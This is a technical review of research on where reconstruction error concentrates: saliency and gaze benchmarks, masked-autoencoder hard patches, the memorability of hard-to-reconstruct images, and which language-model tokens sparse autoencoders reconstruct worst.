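Both surprise-based maps score below a blob in the middle of the image on plain AUC but clearly above it after the correction, so surprise predicts something about gaze beyond what position predicts.

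Jia and Bruce point out that the correction, shuffled AUC, has its own bias, because it favors maps that emphasize the edges of the picture. Suppose a portrait has a face in the middle and everybody looks at the face. A map with high values on the face is right, but the comparison points from other photographs also fall mostly in the middle, and therefore on the face. The map has high values at both kinds of point, so it scores not much above 0.5. Their alternative, farthest-neighbor AUC, takes the comparison points from photographs where people looked in places most different from those in the photograph being scored. In one example with a central subject, a map scored 0.573 on shuffled AUC and 0.762 on farthest-neighbor AUC. However, farthest-neighbor AUC also gives the plain center map some credit back, as the table shows.

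Kato and Harada's error map reached a shuffled AUC of 0.71 on the benchmark that Bylinskii and colleagues describe. One other person's gaze scores 0.64 on that benchmark, and Bylinskii and colleagues estimate that the gaze of an unlimited number of people would score 0.81. Prediction error on a network's features is thus a fairly good guide to where people look, even though the correction in shuffled AUC works against central subjects.

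A fair test of whether reconstruction error is highest on salient regions has to control for position, either by including a center map as a baseline or by comparing patches equally far from the center. It also has to match patches for contrast and fine detail, because textures like gravel and foliage are hard to reconstruct pixel by pixel but are seldom the subject of a photograph. For a vision transformer's activations, the test should report both absolute and relative error, since the two can lead to different conclusions. The dictionary should also have been trained on the kinds of objects that appear in the test, or the experiment will mostly measure the effect of unfamiliar objects.

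Even a test that meets all these conditions would be about human gaze, and a classifier's decision might depend on something else. Some evidence suggests that the two overlap. Figueroa-Flores, Berga and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency for Free*, added a small branch to an image classifier that computes a weight for each location and strengthens the classifier's features there accordingly. They trained only this branch, using object labels and no gaze data. The learned weights predicted gaze competitively with methods trained on recordings of eye movements. Adding a center bias improved the predictions on most of the datasets where that bias is strong, so position helped predict gaze beyond what the learned weights captured.

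### Giving a classifier half of the patches

The most direct evidence about decisions comes from Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Patches Mining for Masked Image Modeling*. They worked with masked autoencoders, which learn about images by predicting the pixels of hidden patches (typically 75% of the image) from the visible ones. The loss on each hidden patch is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. Wang and colleagues noticed that this loss tended to be higher on the objects in a picture than on the background.

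They added a second decoder that learns to rank an image's patches by how hard each would be to fill in. Then they used the ranking in what they call a "toy experiment". They trained three classifiers from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and gave each classifier a different half of the patches.

| Patches the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 80.9% |
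| Half with the highest predicted loss | 79.8% |
| Random half | 79.1% |
| Half with the lowest predicted loss | 78.7% |

This is the order one would expect if hard patches were the informative ones, but the differences are small. The hardest half beats the easiest by 1.1 points, and a classifier that never receives the hardest half scores only 2.2 points below one that receives every patch. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, so the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points, and the gap between the two halves is probably not due to chance in which images were tested. Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for each condition, so it is unclear how much of the gap might come from chance variation in training.

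The experiment did not test the classifier on only the central half of the patches. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the middle, so the high-loss half may owe part of its advantage to position. If the central half also reached 79.8%, ranking patches by loss would have been no better than choosing them by position.

The choice of patches can also be informative in itself, because a vision transformer receives each patch's position along with its content. If the high-loss patches of a picture form the shape of a dog, the classifier can learn from that shape. The low-loss patches leave a hole of the same shape, while a random half of the patches doesn't reveal it. The low-loss classifier came last despite this possible help, which slightly strengthens the case that the content of its patches is less informative. The high-loss classifier's lead over the random one is harder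 to interpret, because it may come partly from the positions of the patches.

The paper's other results are consistent with this and equally modest. Wang and colleagues used the ranking to decide which patches to hide during training. Hiding a growing share of the hardest patches raised the network's eventual accuracy on ImageNet from 82.49% to 82.95%, while favoring the easiest patches lowered it to 82.36%. Hiding the hardest patches in every image throughout training lowered it further, to 81.40%, because the network had little but background to guess the object from.

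An SAE's error differs from this loss because the SAE encodes the activation of the patch itself, while the masked autoencoder has to rebuild a patch it isn't given. A patch that is hard to guess from its surroundings can still be easy to describe. For example, if the face is covered in a photograph of a person on a beach, it is hard to tell from the rest of the image whether the person is smiling. Once the face is visible, a dictionary with a direction for smiles needs only one latent to record this. The general appearance of rippled sand is easy to guess from the sand around it, but an exact description of the ripples takes a great deal of information.

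Wang and colleagues also warn that when the target is raw pixels, patches with a lot of fine detail tend to have high loss whether or not they are meaningful, and that this effect dominates early in training. They therefore repeated their training experiments with networks that predict another vision model's features instead of pixels. This is closer to what an SAE does, but the experiment with half the patches does not compare pixel targets with feature targets.

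### Losing detail everywhere

Besides rebuilding some regions badly, a code can lose the same kind of content in every region, for example by blurring the whole picture. If recognition depends on that content, an error map may give little sign that the loss matters.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that this is what happens. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in pixel space along which a set of images varies most and puts them in order. In photographs, the leading directions describe broad areas of light and color, and the trailing ones describe fine detail. Balestriero and LeCun then trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With only the leading directions that explain 90% of the variance, the classifier reached 45% accuracy.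 With only the trailing directions that explain 20% of the variance, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the percentages add up to more than 100.)

A code that minimizes squared error discards low-variance directions first, as reverse water-filling implies. In this experiment, those directions help recognition more than the high-variance ones do. Balestriero and LeCun also found that their autoencoders learned the high-variance directions early and the low-variance ones only after long training.

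Their next experiment shows that total reconstruction error is a poor measure of how useful the compressed code is for recognition. They trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs in ten categories. Both autoencoders in a pair had the same design, but one was also trained to support a classifier that took its compressed code as input. The two reached the same reconstruction error, yet at a given level of error, the accuracy of a classifier using the code could be anywhere from 50% to almost 90%. The extra training preserved the information needed for recognition and barely increased the squared error, because that information accounts for so little of the variance.

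Backgrounds worsen the conflict between reconstruction and classification. On datasets of objects without backgrounds, Balestriero and LeCun calculated that a code with a fifth as many dimensions as the image could serve both. On TinyImagenet, the two goals aligned only in proportion to the code's size, and fully only when the code was as large as the image. A busy background has a lot of variance, so a code that minimizes squared error devotes much of its capacity to it. Such a code might reconstruct most of a hedge's leaves but lose the markings on a small bird in front of it. The error may still be largest on the hedge, because a small fraction of the hedge's variance can exceed the bird's total variance.

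Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, accept these numbers but dispute the interpretation. Most of the variance in images lies in a few directions. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, five directions hold 90% of the variance and the remaining 3,067 hold the other 10%. A set of the lowest-variance directions that explains 20% of the variance therefore includes nearly every direction, so it's unsurprising that a classifier does well with it. When Ramesh and colleagues compared sets with equal numbers of directions, the highest-variance set was the most useful. The lowest-variance set still gave 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

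Ramesh and colleagues found the same redundancy when they divided images by spatial frequency, which runs from broad shading to fine texture. On ImageNet, classifiers trained on any single frequency band reached more than 60% accuracy. A network trained on one band was right more than 65% of the time, even though people cannot recognize the images in that band at all. If so many parts of an image are enough for the task, a code can discard much of the image and still keep what a classifier needs. They measured variance and accuracy, not reconstruction error, but a squared-error code would discard the low-variance bands first.

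All of these classifiers were trained on the filtered images, but an overseer has to work with a model that has already been trained. Ramesh and colleagues also tested networks trained on ordinary images, filtering only the test images. When they removed the lower frequencies, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The networks relied almost entirely on the high-variance content, even though the rest contained enough information to do the task fairly well.

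This test comes closer to measuring decision relevance than the earlier ones. It suggests that squared-error codes tend to keep what a trained network uses, since both the codes and the network favor high-variance content. However, an image without its low frequencies is unlike anything in the network's training data, so part of the collapse may be a reaction to unfamiliar inputs. The experiment also concerns pixels, whereas an SAE works on activations, and a network can amplify a faint detail in the image until it accounts for a large part of the activation's variance.

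### A game in which the code left out the road tiles

A common example of an autoencoder missing what matters comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained an autoencoder to compress each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers, and a small controller to drive using those numbers and a recurrent network's memory of earlier frames. The game awards points for each new road tile the car reaches, yet the reconstructed frames did not show the tiles. In a version of Doom, their autoencoder accurately reproduced the brick patterns on the walls, which did not affect play.

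The likely reason is that the tiles differ only slightly in shade, so leaving them out adds little squared error compared with leaving out a wall of bricks. An error map would therefore not have drawn attention to the tiles.

The controller still drove well, averaging 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. Steering evidently depends more on the shape of the road than on the boundaries between tiles. Ha and Schmidhuber called the tiles relevant to the task because they affect the game's score, but something can affect the score without affecting the driving decisions. They observed only two games and didn't measure the error region by region, so their observation illustrates a possibility but can't show how common it is.

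### Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

Researchers now train SAEs on many vision transformers, but they mostly publish average errors. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per patch explained 68% to 83% of the variance, depending on the layer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives one figure, 99.78%, for all the patches in its test images. These averages don't show whether the error falls on the main object, such as an aircraft, or on the background.

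The CLIP results also include a check on the model's output, but it is not sensitive enough to show that the error is harmless. Replacing activations with their reconstructions left the classification loss at 6.762 at every layer, to three decimal places. Replacing them with zeros raised the loss only to 6.908, the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 categories. By this measure, the intact model was already close to guessing, which left little room for any damage to show.

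Factory inspection would be a good place to test whether error concentrates on decisive regions, because the defect is usually a small part of the image and people have marked exactly where it is. Nanaumi, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2026), in *SPG*, trained a TopK SAE with 32 active latents on activations from the vision transformer DINOv3 for patches of such images. To map defects, they check whether each patch's activation more closely resembles a reference vector for normal patches or one for defective patches, both built by combining dictionary directions. The maps don't use reconstruction error. On two standard datasets, they separated defective pixels from normal ones with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.96 for types of product absent from the training data.

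So the dictionary contains directions that can point toward a scratch or a missing part. The SAE's reconstruction of a scratched patch might still lose the scratch, if the 32 latents it selects all describe the surrounding metal. Nanaumi and colleagues don't rule this out, because they compare the reference vectors with the original activation rather than the reconstruction.

*Beyond Semantics* comes closest to mapping SAE error. It found lower relative error on patches with unusually large activations, but it groups patches by activation size, not by whether they show an object or affect a decision. A proper map would take little extra work, since training already computes the squared error of every patch. TopK SAEs would make a good first case because, if the theory about fixed budgets carries over, their error should be larger on a face than on empty sky.

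Such a map would need careful reading, because a vision transformer mixes information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activity of individual latents in CLIP to the parts of the image that caused it, which often lay outside the patch where the latent was most active. One latent that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on the eyes and nose. Similarly, a large error on a patch of sky might come from information about the aircraft that the network has stored there, so covering the sky in the image would be the wrong way to test whether the error matters.

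## Are the images that are hardest to reconstruct the ones people remember?

To some extent, they are. Several groups have found that people better remember images whose content is hard to reconstruct from a short code, with correlations as high as 0.58. Much of this correlation could come from differences between kinds of images, because landscapes tend to be both easy to reconstruct and easy to forget. The highest correlations also come from SAEs far smaller than the ones researchers use for interpretability. In addition, people can remember an image that has no bearing on any decision.

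### How researchers measure memorability

The usual test is a game. In the version that Goetschalckx and Wagemans (2019), in *MemCat*, used, people watched a stream of photographs, each for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key whenever they noticed a repeat. The photographs of interest came back once, after 19 to 149 others. An image's memorability score is

$$\frac{H - F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of people who saw the image, $H$ is the number who recognized it the second time, and $F$ is the number who wrongly pressed the key the first time. If 80 out of 100 people recognize the repeat and 6 had pressed the key too early, the score is 0.74.

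Goetschalckx and Wagemans scored 10,000 photographs this way, with about 99 people per image. They then split the participants at random into two halves and found a rank correlation of 0.78 between the halves' hit rates, which shows that people largely agree on which images are memorable. What people remember also differs from where they look, since *Defining Image Memorability using the Visual Memory Schema* (2019) found that saliency maps and eye fixations predict memorability poorly.

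### Sparse codes and human memory

In *From seeing to remembering*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) connected reconstruction error to these scores. They sampled 1,000 units from each of seven layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify objects and scenes. For each layer, they trained a sparse coding model to reconstruct the 1,000 activations from a dictionary of 500 directions. Sparse coding resembles an SAE, but it searches for a good combination of directions for each input, while an SAE's encoder computes one in a single step. A large error is therefore less likely to result from a poor choice of directions.

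In *Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders*, Takmaz, Gatt and Dotlačil (2025) compared the reconstruction error on the Isola dataset's 2,221 scene photographs with the photographs' memorability. At every layer, images with more error tended to be more memorable. They report a correlation of 0.33. People also recognized the hard-to-reconstruct images faster.

An unusual image might be both hard to reconstruct and easy to remember, so Lin and colleagues also measured distinctiveness, the distance from an image's activation to that of its nearest neighbor in the dataset. At layer 5, distinctiveness and error had a correlation of 0.82. After they controlled for layer 5 distinctiveness, layer 7 error still had a partial correlation of 0.16 with memorability, which fell to 0.08 when they also controlled for layer 7 distinctiveness. The result was clearer for response times. Error still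 predicted speed after they controlled for distinctiveness, but distinctiveness no longer did after they controlled for error.

A second worry is that the error may reflect the size of the activations. Jaegle, Mehrpour and colleagues (2019), in *Population response magnitude variation in inferotemporal cortex predicts image memorability*, found that the overall strength of the response in a visual area of monkeys' brains largely accounts for how well images are remembered. If memorable images also produce longer activation vectors in VGG-16, they will tend to have more absolute error even when the code captures the same share of every image. One of the journal's reviewers raised this objection in the *Peer Review Information* and suggested that relative error might show the opposite pattern.

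The published version, *Images with harder-to-reconstruct visual representations leave stronger memory traces* (2024), divides each reconstruction error by the length of the activation. The correlation with memorability was only 0.08 at layer 5, but 0.42 at layer 6 and 0.37 at layer 7. So, at least in the network's last layers, the code tends to miss a larger share of the activation on memorable images.

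### The timed-viewing experiment

Lin and colleagues suspect that something like reconstruction error determines how deeply the brain processes an image. If so, hard-to-reconstruct images should benefit more from extra viewing time. To test this, they chose four groups of 48 photographs, one for each combination of high or low distinctiveness and high or low reconstruction error. In each trial, each of the 45 participants saw six images in rapid succession, for 34, 84 or 167 milliseconds each, and then said whether a test image had been among them.

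Longer viewing did help more when the error was large, as predicted. However, the supplement to the published version puts the size of the effects in perspective. It reports eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in hit rates that goes with each factor:

| Factor | Eta squared |
|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 0.353 |
| Viewing time | 0.285 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.029 |
| Error combined with viewing time | 0.001 |
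| Distinctiveness combined with viewing time | 0.001 |

Distinctiveness accounts for about twelve times as much variation in hit rates as reconstruction error does. Eta squared grows with the square of a difference, so the gap in hit rates between distinctive and ordinary images was roughly three and a half times the gap between hard and easy ones. These shares apply to photographs chosen for their extreme values and would be different in a random sample. The measure of distinctiveness came from layer 5, where it had a correlation of 0.99 with the length of the activation. Measuring the length of the original activation would therefore be a better way to find memorable images than measuring the reconstruction error.

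The experiment was designed to test the interaction between reconstruction error and viewing time. This interaction is statistically significant but tiny, and distinctiveness has an equally small one. In a finer analysis, as viewing time increased, error became a better predictor of which images people recognized, but distinctiveness did not. Evidence from the brain is also weak so far. In *Single neurons in human hippocampus and amygdala track the depth-of-processing*, Shah, Xue and colleagues (2024) counted how many steps the sparse coding model needed to reconstruct each image. These counts had correlations of only 0.08 and 0.06 with the firing of neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories.

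### The choice of network

Takmaz and colleagues used vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. They took a 768-number vector for each image from CLIP or SigLIP2, both trained to match images with text, and trained a small SAE with 100 latents to reconstruct these vectors. The most memorable photograph in MemCat had a squared error of 295, and the least memorable had 219.

Bagheri and Mohsenzadeh (2024), in *Modeling Visual Memorability Assessment with Autoencoders Reveals Characteristics of Memorable Images*, used an ordinary autoencoder built on VGG-16, which rebuilds the picture itself. They trained it on each MemCat photograph once, to imitate a person who sees each image once. The correlations between error and memorability on MemCat vary a great deal:

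| What the model reconstructs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SigLIP2 image vector | 0.58 |
| CLIP image vector | 0.57 |
| Picture, error measured on another network's features | 0.45 |
| DINOv2 image vector | 0.26 |
| Picture, squared pixel error | 0.24 |
| Hidden patches, large pretrained masked autoencoders | 0.06 to 0.12 |

The highest correlations are somewhat inflated because Takmaz and colleagues chose the number of latents that correlated best with memorability, and Bagheri and Mohsenzadeh chose their learning rates the same way. Testing on a new dataset is fairer. On LaMem, a collection of 58,741 photographs, the SAEs trained on MemCat reached correlations of 0.45 with CLIP features and 0.42 with SigLIP2 features.

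Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the network matters so much because training with text helps a model represent the content that makes images memorable, which DINOv2, trained on images alone, would lack. But *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) predicted people's responses from the similarity between images, and DINOv2 worked about as well as CLIP. DINOv2's vectors evidently contain much of the relevant information, but the SAE's error doesn't reflect it. This makes sense if an SAE mainly drops the directions in which a network's vectors vary least, because those directions differ from one network to another. Error depends on both the network and the dictionary, so a result for CLIP may not hold for another model.

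Takmaz and colleagues propose that images people find surprising are no longer unusual for the masked autoencoders, because these models were trained on so many images. Two results give this some support. More than half of MemCat comes from ImageNet, on which these autoencoders were trained, and leaving those images out raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.12 for the smaller model and from 0.06 to 0.10 for the larger one. When Bagheri and Mohsenzadeh trained their own autoencoder for 20 passes through the images instead of one, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

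Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation stayed low on images from outside ImageNet. Size also seems to matter little, since the two models' results are so close. Their loss is also a squared pixel error, a kind of error that did much worse than error measured on features in Bagheri and Mohsenzadeh's experiment.

### Landscapes and everything else

MemCat has 2,000 photographs in each of five categories. Their average memorability scores are 0.53 for landscapes, 0.70 for vehicles, 0.71 for sports, 0.73 for animals and 0.80 for food. Goetschalckx and Wagemans calculated that category alone explains 44% of the variation in scores. A predictor that knew only an image's category would therefore have a correlation of 0.66 with memorability, which is higher than any SAE's. Even one that knew only whether the image was a landscape would reach about 0.61. (Takmaz and colleagues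 use rank correlations, which would be a little lower for such crude predictors.)

An SAE's error could mostly reflect whether an image is a landscape. A wide view of hills or sea has large uniform areas and few separate objects, so a short code may describe it well. In the SAE that Takmaz and colleagues examined most closely, the least memorable images formed a separate cluster, and virtually all of them were landscapes.

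Takmaz and colleagues don't report the correlation between error and memorability within each category, but simple arithmetic narrows the possibilities. If category explains a share $a$ of the variation in memorability and a share $b$ of the variation in error, the overall correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{ab}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the category averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation among images of the same category. With $a = 0.44$, category alone could produce an overall correlation of 0.58 only if it explained at least 76% of the variation in error. That seems high, so some correlation within categories probably remains. If category also explained 44% of the variation in error and the category averages were perfectly correlated, the correlation within categories would be about 0.25. It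 would be higher if the averages were less correlated.

Results within categories also suggest a modest relationship. Bagheri and Mohsenzadeh found that error rose with memorability in every category except food, where it hardly changed. In *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images*, Jing, Huang and colleagues (2024) had people play the memory game with images of a single class, such as dogs or teapots. In all ten classes, images farther from the class average were more memorable, with a correlation of 0.21 for flowers. Distance from the class average measures how unusual an image is, not its reconstruction error, but a small dictionary will often reconstruct unusual images poorly.

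Even a correlation within categories may partly reflect the same contrast. Takmaz and colleagues found that animal photographs were less memorable the more they resembled the average landscape (a correlation of −0.45). A photograph of a distant deer in a meadow is in the animal category, but it may be easy to reconstruct and easy to forget for the same reasons as a photograph of an empty meadow.

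The Isola dataset that Lin and colleagues used has a similar problem. Goetschalckx and Wagemans note that a model given only the scene labels of those photographs predicted memorability with a rank correlation of 0.37, slightly above the 0.33 for reconstruction error. Lin and colleagues controlled for distinctiveness and activation length, but not for the type of scene. A better test would standardize both error and memorability within each category before correlating them. *Get the Picture?* (2019) did this for a different question, and the test would need no new data from MemCat.

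### Small dictionaries

The SAEs of Takmaz and colleagues have 100 latents for 768 numbers. Their decoder adds up at most 100 directions, so it can never reproduce anything outside the space those directions span, however many latents are active. Their error is probably close to what remains after keeping the 100 strongest directions of variation. Lin and colleagues' sparse coding model, with 500 directions for 1,000 units, has the same limitation, but interpretability SAEs usually don't.

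An interpretability SAE usually has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its error comes mostly from missing concepts, encoder mistakes and the limit on active latents. Complex or unusual images might still have the most error, as the theory suggests, but the correlations from small SAEs are only weak evidence of this. Takmaz and colleagues also tried 768 and 1,000 latents, and reconstruction error correlated less with memorability at both sizes than it did with 100.

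These SAEs also encode each image as one vector, so their error can show that a photograph of a street is hard to reconstruct, but not whether the pedestrian or the shop signs make it hard.

### Memorable images and decisive images

Memorability is how well people recognize an image a few minutes later, while decision relevance depends on how an output changes when the input changes. An ordinary stop sign is easy to forget because it looks like so many others, but a self-driving car that misses it won't brake. People are more likely to remember a hot-air balloon above the same junction, even though it should make no difference to the car.

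Memorability also depends on what else people have seen. Zhao and colleagues found that people more often mistake a new image for a repeat if they have already seen a similar one, so the same photograph can get a different memorability score in a different series. A classifier that processes each image separately gives the same answer whatever images came before.

Memorable images can even be less useful for training a classifier. Jing and colleagues trained one classifier on the 250 most memorable images of each class and another on the 250 least memorable. The first classified 76% of new images correctly and the second 80%, probably because forgettable images are more typical of their class. This result doesn't show which images a finished model's decisions depend on. *Get the Picture?* compared how easily people could categorize an image with how well they remembered it, and found a correlation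 of −0.07 within categories, which is indistinguishable from zero.

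## Which tokens do language-model dictionaries reconstruct worst?

Nobody has a good description yet of the tokens that dictionaries reconstruct worst. In GPT-2, a small model, rare tokens have larger errors than common ones. In larger models, the size of the error can largely be predicted from the full activation, and wide dictionaries reconstruct much the same tokens badly as narrow ones do. Simpler properties, such as the model's loss or the length of the activation vector, predict the error much less well. The most interesting tokens to test would be those where a model chooses between lines of reasoning, but measurements of SAE error on them are hard to find.

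### Predicting the size of the error

Engels and colleagues examined SAEs that other groups had trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This gave them about 247,000 activations.

They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probe's task was to predict the size of the error:

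$$\|e\|^2 \approx a \cdot x + c$$

The probe's weights $a$ and offset $c$ were fitted on 150,000 activations, and the probe was tested on the other 97,000. For most SAEs, it explained 70% to 95% of the variance in error size between tokens. It did worse in the first and last few layers.

These percentages show that the error is predictable, not that it is concentrated. If the error ranged only from 9 to 11 across tokens, a probe could still explain 90% of that variation. Engels and colleagues don't calculate how much of the total error falls on the worst tokens.

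A linear probe on the activation can predict the squared length of the dictionary's error when that error consists of missing concepts. Suppose the dictionary lacks two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other and to all the others. When present, the first adds a vector of length 2 to the activation and the second adds one of length 3, so omitting them adds 4 and 9 to the squared error. A probe that multiplies the activation's component along the first direction by 2 and its component along the second by 3, then sums the results, gives 4 when only the first concept is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. Engels and colleagues prove that such a probe always exists if all directions are at right angles and each concept has the same strength whenever it is present.

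The probe's success doesn't prove that missing concepts cause the error, because activations contain much other information. Delisle and Tan's linear regressions on activations from eight models explained 91% to 95% of the variance in the log of a token's frequency, 91% to 99% in the log of its position, and 62% to 76% in the model's uncertainty about the next token. A probe for error size could be combining all of these.

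### Surprise as an explanation

Engels and colleagues compared the probe, which predicts error size from the whole activation, with four simpler predictors: token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's norm, and the model's loss. They used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with 131,000 latents, about 60 of them active on average. The probe did much better than all four, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. Those layers mostly process each token separately, which would explain why the token itself matters most there.

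The activation predicted the error better than the loss or L0 did, which is evidence that the badly reconstructed tokens are not just the surprising ones. The loss and L0 both measure how much information a token carries, the loss in bits and L0 in latents. If either determined the size of the error, it should have predicted the error about as well as the activation did.

The evidence is weaker than it appears, though, partly because a language model's loss normally belongs to the position where the model makes the prediction. In "The keys to the RED cabinet in Szombathely", the model predicts the town's name from its activation on "in", so the high loss belongs to "in", not the name. Engels and colleagues don't specify which alignment they used. If they used the usual one, their comparison tests whether the error is large on the token before a surprising one, rather than on the surprising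 token itself.

In that case, the loss also depends heavily on chance. Delisle and Tan's regression on the whole activation in Gemma 2 9B explained 70% of the variance in entropy, which is the average next-token loss under the model's own predictions, but only 37% of the variance in the actual loss. Much of the rest depends on which token happened to come next, which cannot affect the SAE's error because the SAE receives only the current activation. Even if error size perfectly followed the linearly predictable part of the loss, the loss would therefore explain only about 37% of the variance in error size. The loss was bound to predict error size much worse than the whole activation, so entropy would have been a fairer predictor to test.

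L0 has a different weakness, since it counts only the concepts the dictionary found in the activation. A token with ten concepts, seven of them missing from the dictionary, could have a large error but as few active latents as an ordinary token that the dictionary reconstructs almost perfectly.

The comparison therefore rules out only the simplest version of the idea that surprise is the main explanation for the errors. The results are still consistent with a moderate tendency for uncertain or complex tokens to have larger errors.

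### Rare tokens

The clearest link between error and information comes from Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*. They gave GPT-2 single tokens and pairs of tokens without other text, and measured how well a widely used set of public SAEs reconstructed the activations. In all three layers they report, single tokens that are more frequent in web text had lower squared error. More frequent tokens also activated fewer latents. The effect on error was weaker for pairs, possibly because rare pairs often consist of common tokens.

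The theory predicts this for rare concepts, and some short sequences appear in an SAE's training data more than a million times as often as others. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in these SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that, of the latents in GPT-2's first layer that respond to only one token, 72% respond to one of the 10,000 most common tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so common tokens have roughly ten times as many single-token latents per token as the rest. Rare tokens have to share latents, which makes them harder to reconstruct exactly.

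It is less clear how much frequency matters in ordinary text, where an activation also reflects the context. Each token has a fixed frequency, so if frequency had a large effect, token identity would predict the error well. It did not in the later layers of Gemma 2 9B. However, Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, more than the number of activations Engels and colleagues used for fitting. A regression with a separate value for each token would have had few or no examples of most rare tokens, and might have underestimated their effect.

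Dooms and Wilhelm also tried giving the SAE a table with one vector per token. The SAE adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction, so the latents only have to represent what the context contributes. At layer 8 of GPT-2, SAEs with the table reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active latents. Ordinary SAEs evidently use a substantial share of their active latents to represent the token itself, even about two-thirds of the way through the network.

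### Why wider dictionaries fail on the same tokens

Widening a dictionary mostly shrinks the error a little on every token and leaves the ranking of tokens much as it was. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs of different widths from the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 60 active latents. Multiplying the narrower SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted the wider SAE's error well, although less accurately as the difference in width grew. If rare concepts were the main problem, a wider dictionary would have room for more of them, and the error would fall sharply on tokens with newly added concepts and stay about the same elsewhere.

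To understand what remains, they split the error vector into two parts:

$$e = Bx + n$$

$B$ is a fixed matrix, chosen to make $Bx$ as close as possible to the error over many activations. $Bx$ is called the linear error, and the remainder, $n$, the nonlinear error. Depending on the SAE, the linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. Predicting the error vector is harder than predicting its size, because the matrix has to predict thousands of numbers for each token instead of one.

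In the middle layers, with about 60 active latents per token, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The same was true of the individual tokens in a sample of 100. In layers farther from the middle, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

Engels and colleagues explain this by assuming that the error has three sources:

- concepts that the dictionary lacks
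- dense content, which no short sum of directions can represent
- mistakes that the SAE introduces when it represents concepts it does have, such as giving them the wrong strength

When a dictionary lacks a concept, that concept's component of the activation stays largely unchanged in the reconstruction error. A matrix can predict this part of the error from the activation, so it counts as linear error. Wider dictionaries lack fewer concepts, so they have less linear error. The SAE's own mistakes come from a nonlinear calculation, so a matrix cannot easily predict them. Adding latents may not reduce these mistakes if each token still uses about 60 of them.

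They tested this account on artificial activations, made by adding known amounts of each kind of error to SAE reconstructions. Their estimates of dense content and of introduced mistakes correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on activations being structured like SAE reconstructions.

Other tests give weaker support to this account. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained. The latents trained on the linear error scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer nameable concepts, but the differences are small. Both parts raise the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

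The encoder's choice of latents seems to cause only a small part of the error. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for a better combination of latents for each activation, which reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Other possible causes include slightly wrong dictionary directions and content that doesn't fit the sparse format.

### The error that more latents cannot remove

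A related puzzle comes from the 2024 paper that applied TopK to language models, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. As Engels and colleagues describe it, the best fit to the relation between dictionary size and error was a power law plus a constant. With $M$ for the number of latents, such a law has the form

$$\text{error}(M) \approx c + k\,M^{-\gamma}$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as the dictionary grows, but the constant $c$ remains. For example, suppose $c$ is 0.1 and the second term starts at 0.2 and halves each time the dictionary quadruples in width. The total error then falls from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125, approaching 0.1. The 2024 paper suggested that the constant might come from dense content, such as random noise spread over all directions.

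Engels and colleagues split the error into linear and nonlinear parts and extrapolated the trends for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the available dictionary widths to ever wider ones. The projected total error leveled off above the nonlinear error. If the trends continue, the error that remains however wide the dictionary gets consists of the nonlinear error plus some linear error, which they attribute to dense content.

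Tokens with a large nonlinear error are likely to remain badly reconstructed no matter how wide the dictionary becomes. Allowing more active latents per token lowers the nonlinear error, but it gives an overseer a longer description to read.

### Long vectors

High-error tokens might simply be those with long activation vectors, regardless of their content. Length matters because an SAE's score for a latent is roughly the activation's length multiplied by how well its direction matches the latent's. Doubling the length without changing the direction therefore doubles the score, apart from offsets.

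A longer activation vector increases all of a token's latent scores together, so it doesn't change which latents TopK selects. BatchTopK selects the highest scores across the whole batch, so tokens with longer activations get more active latents. This flexible budget is meant to help complex inputs, but part of it goes to tokens with long activations whether or not they are complex.

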